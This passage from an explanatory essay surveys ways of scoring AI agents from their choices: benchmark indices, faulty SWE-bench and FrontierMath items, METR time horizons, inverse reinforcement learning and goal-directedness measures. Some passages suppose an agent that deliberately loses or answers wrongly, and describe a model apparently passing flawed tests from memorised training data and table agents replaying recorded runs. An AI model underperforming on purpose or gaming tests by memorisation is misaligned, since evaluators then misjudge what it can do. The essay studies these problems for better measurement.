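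The single number predicts some models' scores less well than others. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis of essentially the same data, which found a second dimension and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. The single number used by Ho and colleagues still explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

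They also list other weaknesses. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most of the available scores are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its influence, although the questions are the same. Working with individual questions would avoid this form of ballot-stuffing, but for many benchmarks nobody has published those results.

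Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty:

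| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level more sharply, but tells us less about models that are far above or below it.

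The index also reports uncertainty. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 points, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. These intervals mostly overlap, so it is unclear which model is ahead. The two anchor models have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores by definition.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can change when new results come in for other models, because the calculation fits all the results together. The index therefore fails Arrow's independence condition, as win rates do. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Developers may also publish only their best results, so scores are not missing at random. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards.

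The FAQ also claims that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the assumed shape of the curve. We could stretch the upper half of the scale, for both abilities and difficulties, and redraw the curves to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but recent progress would look faster. Ho and colleagues also found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data just as well as the original curve, so the fit gives no reason to prefer it. They estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users were more impressed by the earlier step. They suggest that sparse early data may explain the mismatch, but it is also possible that equal distances on this scale don't correspond to anything users care about.

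### Hard or broken?

A task can have a low success rate because it is hard or because it is defective. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

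They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, which is 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name isn't in the description, so a programmer who fixes the bug but calls the function something else fails the tests. In another problem, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

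If none of the 82 problems could be solved as stated, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. Anyone using a curve that climbs towards 100% would infer from a score of 83.6% that the perfect programmer's ability was only moderately above the benchmark's difficulty.

Worse, some models did solve faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, so it had apparently seen the release notes in its training data. Under item response theory, such a success would count as evidence of exceptional ability, because hardly any other models solved the problem.

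A careful statistician can catch some of these cases. If weak agents pass a task as often as strong ones, its slope is close to zero, which is a reason to check the task. But this doesn't work for a task that nobody passes. It may also fail if the newest models are both the most able and the most likely to have seen the answers, because the slope then looks normal.

OpenAI used results to decide which problems to read, but it had to read them to find out what was wrong. Even reading had missed some faults before. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had all passed a 2024 review in which three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems to remove faulty ones. Because the new audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, it would also have missed most tests that accept a wrong solution, which make a task look easy and draw no complaints.

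OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

FrontierMath had similar trouble, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a new version that addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of the 50 hardest problems, which made up Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7, so a mathematician who solved all 50 correctly could have lost marks on as many as 19. Ho and colleagues used both SWE-bench Verified and the old version of FrontierMath among their 38 benchmarks.

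### Asking the policies

A tester who can't trust success rates could at least run an agent she understands completely. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, considers using the average score of an agent that acts at random. This needs no population of test-takers, but he regards it as little more than a baseline. The Two Coins Game shows why. A player who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random wins a third of the rounds however biased the coins are, because one of the three guesses is always right. By this measure, the fair game and the 80% game are equally hard, but the best player earns more in the 80% game, and only that game rewards learning.

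She could instead run a great many agents, starting with the simplest. This is how she would find the simplest optimal policy, whose complexity was the 2013 paper's measure of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo also gives a looser rule in that paper, that an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it. She can apply this rule without looking inside the box by writing down every short program for an agent in some language, running each one, and noting which succeed. "Always press left" turns up almost immediately and opens the box whose password is twenty lefts. For the box with a random password, she will probably need a program that contains all twenty presses, and there are about a million of those. The two boxes now get very different difficulties, although a blind guesser can't tell them apart.

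The computation required roughly doubles with every extra bit in the program, which restricts the method to small environments. Hernández-Orallo tried it on cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule, with agents placed among the cells. The tester also has to choose a language for writing the policies, which moves the problem of choosing a reference machine from the environments to the agents.

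She also has to decide what counts as success. The best possible result may be hard to determine, so Hernández-Orallo considers dividing each policy's length by its average score and taking the smallest ratio. In his example, a policy one bit long scores 0.42, and the best policy two bits long scores 0.78. The ratios are 2.38 and 2.56, so the one-bit policy determines the difficulty even though it scores lower. Using this ratio implies that doubling the score justifies exactly twice the length, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

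Some evidence from letter series supports the definition. In the C-test, the program that generates a series is also the solution, so Hernández-Orallo could calculate each item's difficulty before anyone took the test. People did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. He argues that tests in interactive environments should also use the complexity of the solution, rather than the complexity of the task, which Legg and Hutter used.

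He would also drop their rapidly shrinking weights. The C-test used

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h}),$$

where $h$ is the difficulty, $x_{i,h}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ series at that difficulty, and Hit is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $e$ is 0, all difficulties count equally, and if it is positive, hard ones count more. This answers Hibbard's complaint about too much credit for easy questions. But knowing how hard the tasks are doesn't tell us how much to value success at each level. Two agents can have the same total although one of them never fails an easy task and the other solves more of the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo says that the choice between them depends on what we want to know.

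### Harder questions for better agents

The test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 saves time by using the known complexity of each environment to choose which one to present next. It begins with a very simple environment and a short trial. If the agent does well, the next environment is more complex, and if it does badly, the next one is simpler. The trials gradually get longer, so the tester can stop at any time, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs. Rewards in every environment are balanced so that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero.

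Computerised exams adapt in the same way, but they use difficulties estimated from earlier candidates' results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe needed a label that works for an agent unlike any seen before, so they chose a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. But the label describes the environment, and a complex environment may be easy, as they acknowledged in 2010. Hernández-Orallo later wrote that a set of tests built along these lines did not approximate difficulty satisfactorily. Bad labels do more harm in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the labels also determine which questions the agent gets.

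### How long would it take a person?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, labels each task with the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It then fits a curve much like the one in item response theory to each AI model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

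Because METR bases task difficulty on how long people take, it could in principle compare two agents that have no tasks in common. In the example of the two laboratories, timing the same group of people in both crates would be enough. Ho and colleagues checked whether their own scale, which doesn't use human times, agrees with METR's. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that appear in both and tested it on the rest. Their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. Both methods focus on programming and reasoning, so some agreement was to be expected, but they could easily have disagreed more.

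Human time has limits as a measure of difficulty for machines. Adding up ten thousand numbers by hand takes a person hours and a computer almost no time. Hernández-Orallo warns that measures of difficulty based on people can mislead when applied to machines, because many tasks that are very hard for one are very easy for the other. Measuring human time also requires paying skilled people to finish the tasks, which gets expensive as agents become more capable. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, was already at that limit.

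### Reading the tasks

A single number for difficulty, wherever it comes from, can't explain why Claude does well at programming and badly with images. The tester has to know what each task requires to explain that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them.

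They propose to test an AI system on several tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. A system might do better than 90% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning. They want to keep the tasks private, so that no system has seen the answers, and to have an independent party check the tasks and the results. They also suggest that item response theory could combine the scores within a faculty, where a single dimension is more plausible than across all ten.

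Burnell and colleagues' framework doesn't take into account how an AI system works, but it depends heavily on what is in the tasks. Shane Legg, who co-wrote it, had once hoped with Hutter to weight all computable environments by a single formula and leave humans out of it. The new framework is much easier to use, but it isn't ready. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also admit that a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test, a problem that can't be detected from percentiles.

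ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates individual questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for how much a question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, and had a language model apply them. Using 63 tasks and 15 language models, they trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text without ratings, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not trained on, as one would expect if the ratings capture something about the questions themselves. Difficulty estimated from results can't be used to make predictions about a new question, because there are no results for it yet.

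In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) argue that AI researchers need, but lack, a theory that would let them vary the properties of a task and predict the effect on an agent. Aircraft engineers have a comparable theory, so they can calculate how a change in wind speed would affect a plane.

For the Two Coins Game, we can work out a small piece of such a theory. The counter should guess 2 if the coins land heads more than two thirds of the time. With a bias of 80%, it takes about 18 rounds for the share of heads to be reliably above that threshold, using the usual standard of two standard errors. With a bias of 70%, it takes about 380. The second game therefore takes about twenty times longer to learn, but mistakes in it matter less, since guessing 1 instead of 2 loses only 0.07 points a round, compared with 0.32 in the first. We could calculate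 this without running an agent, but only because we knew there were coins in the box.

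## Can choices be judged when the agent's goal is unknown?

Averages, votes, ultrafilters and estimates of ability all rest on the assumption that an agent is trying to earn the reward. Legg and Hutter worried about an agent that never works out what the task is. An agent could also understand the task but want something else.

Suppose an agent that wants to lose plays the Two Coins Game. It guesses 0 if more than half of the coins so far have landed heads, and 2 if fewer have. When the coins land heads 80% of the time, it soon guesses 0 in every round and earns about 4 points in 100 rounds. A player who guesses at random earns about 33. Any comparison by score ranks the random player higher, even though only the losing agent has learned something about the coins.

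### Paperclips and staples

In 2025 Jessica Taylor objected to scoring intelligence by any fixed objective, including Legg and Hutter's rewards. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is not stupid just because it makes few staples. But a good paperclip maker and a good staple maker would share many aims, such as getting energy. AI researchers call these convergent instrumental goals, because they help with almost any final goal. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve them. Like Legg and Hutter, she would test agents in many environments, so that one piece of bad luck has little effect on the result.

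Taylor's definition still favours some final goals over others. Suppose two paperclip makers each start with one unit of energy. Every day they can turn their energy into paperclips or leave it to grow by 10%. One of them values a paperclip tomorrow at 95% of a paperclip today. Waiting a day is worth 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 to it, so it waits. The other values tomorrow's paperclip at 85%, so waiting is worth only 0.935, and it turns all its energy into paperclips immediately. Both have chosen correctly by their own standards. After 30 days the patient one has 17 units of energy and the impatient one has none, so by her definition the patient one is far more intelligent.

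Taylor acknowledges that impatient agents would do badly, as would an agent whose goal is to die as soon as possible. She adds that extreme patience can be foolish too. Without a deadline, the patient paperclip maker faces the same calculation every day, so it keeps waiting and never makes any paperclips.

Critics also pointed out that many tasks have only one step. An agent answering one mathematics question has no time to gather anything. We could grade the answer, but a system that deliberately gives wrong answers would look stupid, which is the problem Taylor wanted to avoid. She replied that tasks with many steps matter more for intelligent agency, and that some generalisation might cover single-step tasks.

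Her definition raises a further difficulty for a black-box comparison, because the experimenter has to recognise energy. A light in the window of a sealed box could indicate a charged battery or be a decoration. The experimenter could instead count how many different outcomes the agent can still bring about, an idea that came up in the same discussion, but then she needs to know what would follow from actions the agent hasn't taken.

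### An agent that always goes left

Perhaps she can work out the goal from the choices and then judge the agent by that. Suppose a box has a left door and a right door, and an agent always goes left. At least three explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | How good its choices are |
|---|---|---|
| To go left | It picks the door it prefers | Perfect |
| To go right | It picks the door it likes less | As bad as possible |
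| Nothing | It follows a habit | There is nothing to judge |

Watching the agent go left another ten thousand times won't distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict that it will. So the record doesn't show what the agent wants or whether it is good at getting it.

The usual way out is to assume that the agent chooses well. Economists do this when they infer what people prefer from what they buy. In AI the corresponding problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a good policy, while the inverse problem starts with a policy and looks for rewards that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards these are when the policy is optimal and the environment is known. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ exactly when, for every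 action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for arriving at each place. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between places under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities for action $a$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the total future reward from each place if the agent sticks to its policy. The inequality therefore means the agent would never gain by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy.

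In the two-door example, where the agent can choose again after every move, this condition reduces to $R(\text{left}) \ge R(\text{right})$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 100 and 99, or 5 and 5.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in other units. An observer also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour is optimal for an indifferent agent. Amin and Singh accept both limits and concentrate on the remaining ambiguity, which arises because two sets of rewards can differ in more than their units and still lead to the same behaviour in one environment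 but different behaviour in another.

### More boxes, and what is in them

A second environment can help. Suppose, for example, that earlier choices have shown that an agent likes cheese best, bread second and an empty room least. We can set the reward for cheese to 1 and for the empty room to 0, but the reward for bread could be anything in between. Now suppose the left door leads to bread, and the right door leads to cheese half the time and to the empty room otherwise. If the agent goes left, bread is worth at least 0.5 to it. The experimenter then changes the chance of cheese to 75% and watches again. Each choice halves the remaining range, so after ten choices she knows the reward for bread to within about a thousandth.

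Amin and Singh prove a similar result in general. If the experimenter can give the environment any rules, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to find the rewards, apart from the choice of units. If she has to choose from a fixed collection of environments, a simple method that picks the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as any other method.

But she can draw these conclusions only because she knows what is behind the doors. Without knowing the chance of cheese, she learns only that the agent prefers the left door's effects, whatever they are, to the right door's. Amin and Singh's calculation takes the matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ as given, and these describe how the environment works. The experimenter is using information about the box to make up for not knowing the agent's goal, so this is no longer a black-box comparison.

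The agent also has to know what is behind the doors. If it wrongly believes that the chance of cheese is 10%, it may go left even though it much prefers cheese to bread, and the experimenter will overestimate the reward for bread. Amin and Singh rule out such mistakes by assuming that the agent acts optimally.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

People are not optimal, and their mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore look for both a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

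Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. An agent that always goes left might therefore want anything, even if we know its complete policy and exactly how the environment works. Adding more environments, which was so useful with an optimal agent, thus no longer solves the problem.

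Suppose a helper must choose between a left and a right door for an agent, without knowing which one the agent wants. Choosing the wrong door is a disaster. Tossing a coin loses, on average, half of what is at stake, whichever door the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss, so no helper can guarantee a better result than the coin toss.

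The obvious remedy is Occam's razor. An agent that wants to go right but chooses the wrong door every single time seems a needlessly complicated idea. So we could measure the Kolmogorov complexity of each pair and accept the simplest one. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work, because some silly pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
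| Every action is worth 0 | Follow $\pi$, whatever the rewards are |
| An action is worth 1 if $\pi$ prescribes it and 0 otherwise | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| An action is worth −1 if $\pi$ prescribes it and 0 otherwise | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that explains the policy reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three pairs consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so none is much more complex than the policy.

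Similarly, an agent's policy is also compatible with the opposite rewards, which would mean that it dislikes everything it seemed to want. For any pair $(p, R)$, we can reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner so that it reverses the signs back before it does anything else. The new pair produces exactly the same policy and is only slightly longer.

Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and all the others are enormously long, which is the reference machine problem again. They also find that complexity measures that count running time don't help. The planner that ignores rewards, for example, takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

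### Is the right answer complicated?

The theorems show that some wrong pairs are nearly as simple as possible. The right pair might be simpler still, so the theorems don't show that Occam's razor picks a wrong one. For that conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that any pair we would accept as a reasonable account of a human being is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They call this a conjecture and argue for it informally.

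Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair has to record which human choices are biased and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A list of choices contains the prices people offered, but somebody has to decide that paying more because of one's social security number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't. They add that people from different cultures judge the same behaviour differently, and that even one person's judgements can depend on the order of the questions. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes, though people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

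Critics replied that the same reasoning would rule out physics. We can explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and laws, but we could also say that it began empty and has one law, "then everything happens that in fact happened". This explanation, too, is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history, yet most physicists wouldn't conclude that Occam's razor is useless. The shortest description might well be the true laws and initial conditions, and in that case the one-law explanation is a little longer because it has to contain them. Likewise, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of that person's actual goals and way of thinking. The critics add that a complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available.

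This is a good reply to the informal arguments, but it leaves the right answer with a narrow lead. Suppose the true pair is the simplest and its opposite is ten bits longer. If every extra bit halves the weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, Occam's razor favours the true pair by about 1,000 to 1. But a change of language can reverse a ten-bit difference. A language with a built-in command for picking the lowest number, and none for picking the highest, might well make the opposite pair shorter. In physics, a choice between theories this close can often wait for another experiment, but no experiment on the agent's behaviour can help here, because both pairs predict the same choices in every situation.

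People nevertheless guess each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned all of these assumptions from observation. One of their examples is a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens, giving him four of a kind. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but her call fits either one because her estimate of who is ahead would also be reversed.

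We could probably find out by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. But then we would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't do without assumptions of this kind.

None of this matters if we only want to predict what an agent will do. The rule "it always goes left" predicts the choices at the two doors perfectly without mentioning a goal. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the same distinction, between attributing preferences to people to predict them and doing so to satisfy them. Judging a choice requires the second kind of attribution, because a choice is good or bad only in relation to what the agent wants.

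### Short goals and long policies

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to score a policy without being told its goal. Her idea is that an agent is intelligent if its goal is easy to state but hard to achieve. She considers every possible utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each history, and every possible prior $\zeta$, which represents what the agent believes about its environment at the start. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if, for some choice of $U$ and $\zeta$,

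$$K(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + K(U) + g$$

for every policy $\pi'$ that would do at least as well as $\pi$ at achieving $U$ if $\zeta$ were correct. $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The prior $\zeta_0$ gives simpler environments more weight, much as Legg and Hutter do, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the agent's beliefs are from it, in bits.

Suppose stating a goal takes 50 bits, the agent's beliefs are 100 bits away from $\zeta_0$, and the shortest policy that does as well as the agent is 1,000 bits long. The agent's score is then at least 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850.

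The agent that always goes left scores about zero because, although it achieves the goal "go left" perfectly, its policy is hardly longer than the statement of that goal. Supposing that it wants to go right doesn't raise its score, because every policy, including the shortest, does at least as well at that goal. We also can't raise an arbitrary policy's score by inventing the goal "do whatever this policy does", because that goal takes as many bits to state as the policy. For the same reason, an agent that plays a long random sequence from memory gets a low score, though it ranked above much cleverer agents under some free ultrafilters.

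Kosoy at first thought that a definition based only on program length couldn't work. The best policy can be described briefly as "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs", so it could never be much more complex than the goal and the beliefs together. She later noticed that this argument fails for an agent with beliefs like $\zeta_0$, which takes every computable environment into account. No program can compute these beliefs, so there may be no program for the best policy either, and $g$ can be infinite.

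She also gives a version that counts computing time and memory as well as program length. This suits chess better, because it includes the enormous search that a short program would need to play perfectly. Like Levin's measure, it takes the logarithm of the time, so searching through all the combinations of a 20-press password adds about as much to the total as storing the password.

Changing the programming language shifts these scores by at most a fixed amount, which is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure. But if two agents' scores differ by less than that amount, which agent scores higher still depends on the language.

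Kosoy's definition avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by giving credit only for doing well. An agent that pursued a difficult goal and always got it exactly wrong would get credit for the opposite goal. This assumption about what makes a good explanation is fairly natural, but it doesn't always determine the goal, since two utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy conjectured that very intelligent agents still have well-defined goals. She now thinks her formal statement of this is false, though some variant might hold.

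The definition uses the agent's beliefs about the environment rather than the environment itself, so an agent that reasons well from false beliefs can still score highly. But it also requires the agent's complete policy, which a record of choices doesn't contain. Even with the policy, nobody could calculate the score in general, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

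### How well does a goal predict the mouse?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that people can calculate, at least in small environments. They take up an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing a goal to something if this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over a random guess:

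$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options in each. $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability of the agent's actual choice under a model that pursues the utility function $U$ with skill $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. If $\beta$ is 0, the model chooses at random. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably it picks the best option.

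In the paper's example, a mouse smells whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model assigns a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

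A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a high score. MacDermott and colleagues allow $\beta$ to be negative, because consistently missing the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. They note that one could instead give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. Without that change, the agent that wants to lose the coin game finally gets a positive score.

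When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, and the experimenter must choose which variables these functions may depend on. For example, a mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its MEG for cheese is 0, but if utility depends on where the mouse ends up, its MEG is 0.69. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which would make it pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the experimenter leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be far too low.

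They tested MEG in a small grid world, where an agent tries to get from one corner to another without being blown over a cliff. As they replaced more of an optimal agent's moves with random ones, its MEG fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The optimal agent's MEG for the official goal fell, because more policies could succeed, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. When they considered other possible goals, its MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved like an agent whose only goal was to reach those squares.

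An experimenter can calculate MEG without a description of the environment, but she needs to run her own policies in it and measure whatever the goal might depend on. A record of the agent's past choices isn't enough. The environment can still be a sealed box, as long as she can keep using it and the window shows what she needs to measure.

MEG also isn't a measure of intelligence. It can be higher in a long game than in a short one simply because there are more decisions to predict. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get completely different scores if those moves lead to different parts of the environment.

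### Telling the agent what to want

In one informal proposal, testers choose the goals themselves instead of trying to find the agent's own, and measure how much they have to tell the agent, or change about it, before it achieves them. A weather vane points into the wind perfectly without instructions, but it would have to be completely rebuilt to do anything else. A more general agent might need only a short message to achieve a new goal.

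For each goal $G$, let $S_G(m)$ be the best score that the agent reaches after a change of size $m$ or less. The agent's general intelligence is then

$$\sum_G w_G \int_0^\infty \lambda(m)\,S_G(m)\,dm,$$

where $w_G$ is the importance of the goal and $\lambda(m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows, so that large changes count for less. In a practical test, the only change might be a text file that the agent can read, with $m$ as the length of the file. The people who build the agents would know the environments in advance but not the goals.

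Suppose a robot scores 0 until it gets a message of ten characters and 1 after that, while a simpler device can't read and always scores 0.6. If the weights are $\lambda(m) = \frac{1}{100}e^{-m/100}$, the robot gets 0.90 and the device gets 0.60. If the weights shrink ten times faster, with $\lambda(m) = \frac{1}{10}e^{-m/10}$, the robot gets 0.37 and the device still gets 0.60. Changing how fast the weights shrink can thus reverse the ranking, much as changing the reference machine can.

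The testers also need to know more about the environment than they would for a score that the box outputs by itself. Each goal is a formula that depends on what happens in the environment, so the testers have to know what can happen there and be able to observe it. They also have to decide how much weight to give each goal, just as Legg and Hutter had to weight their environments.

The proposal also does not entirely remove the assumption that the agent is trying. Its author warns that tests of humans would be misleading if the imposed goals conflicted with their own. A test would likewise be misleading for a paperclip maker that reads a request for staples, understands it and goes on making paperclips. If its goal is stored separately from the rest of its program, a small change might redirect it, but to find that change the testers would have to try every small change or look inside the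 agent.

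## What can differ between agents that make the same choices?

Suppose the experimenter knows what two agents want, gives both the same box, and watches them press the same buttons and earn the same reward. One agent may have worked out what to do while the other is playing back a recording. Alexander showed that such playback is always possible if nothing in the box happens by chance.

### Recordings and tables

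Alexander's proof takes the actions $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and so on from one run of agent A and defines a second agent B by

$$B(r_1, o_1, \dots, r_i, o_i) = a_i.$$

B's action depends only on the turn number. The environment's response depends only on the actions so far, so B gets the same reward as A on every turn and the same total.

A single recording usually fails if two boxes require different presses, but a table can handle both. Each line of the table contains a history and the action that A took after it. If A plays 20 steps in each of $n$ boxes, the table needs at most $20n$ lines. It may need fewer, because A does the same thing in two boxes for as long as they look the same. A table for a thousand known boxes needs at most 20,000 lines, which fit in a small file.

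However, a table that covers every possible history grows exponentially with the number of observations. If the window can show ten things at each step, there are 10 histories after one observation, 100 after two, and so on up to $10^{20}$ after twenty. The table needs about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ lines. At one byte per line, it would fill more than a hundred million one-terabyte disks.

How much a good score tells us therefore depends on what the table's maker could know in advance. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, holds as a core principle that the test taker must not know what the test will be. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games without instructions. The games involve no chance, so Alexander's proof applies to each of them, and anyone who had seen a winning run could replay it. ARC Prize does not publish the games for its main ranking and requires AI companies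 not to retain them. It calls this set only "semi-private" because it has to send the games to the companies' servers.

ARC Prize also compares scores on published and unpublished tasks. A table built from the published tasks would do well on them but fail on the unpublished ones. When outside developers submit a system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, ARC Prize accepts the score only if the two results are within 3 percentage points of each other. It allows a 15-point difference for ARC-AGI-3, whose published games are harder than the unpublished ones.

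Chance can make even a published box hard to memorise, since twenty rounds of the Two Coins Game can go in about 3.5 billion ways. But chance helps to distinguish a recording from an agent that adapts only if the best action depends on earlier rounds. When the coins always have an 80% chance of heads, a recording of "2, 2, 2, …" does as well as any agent could. If the experimenter instead picks the chance of heads at random before each game, the same recording averages only 0.04 a round in games where that chance is 20%, while the player who counts heads adapts.

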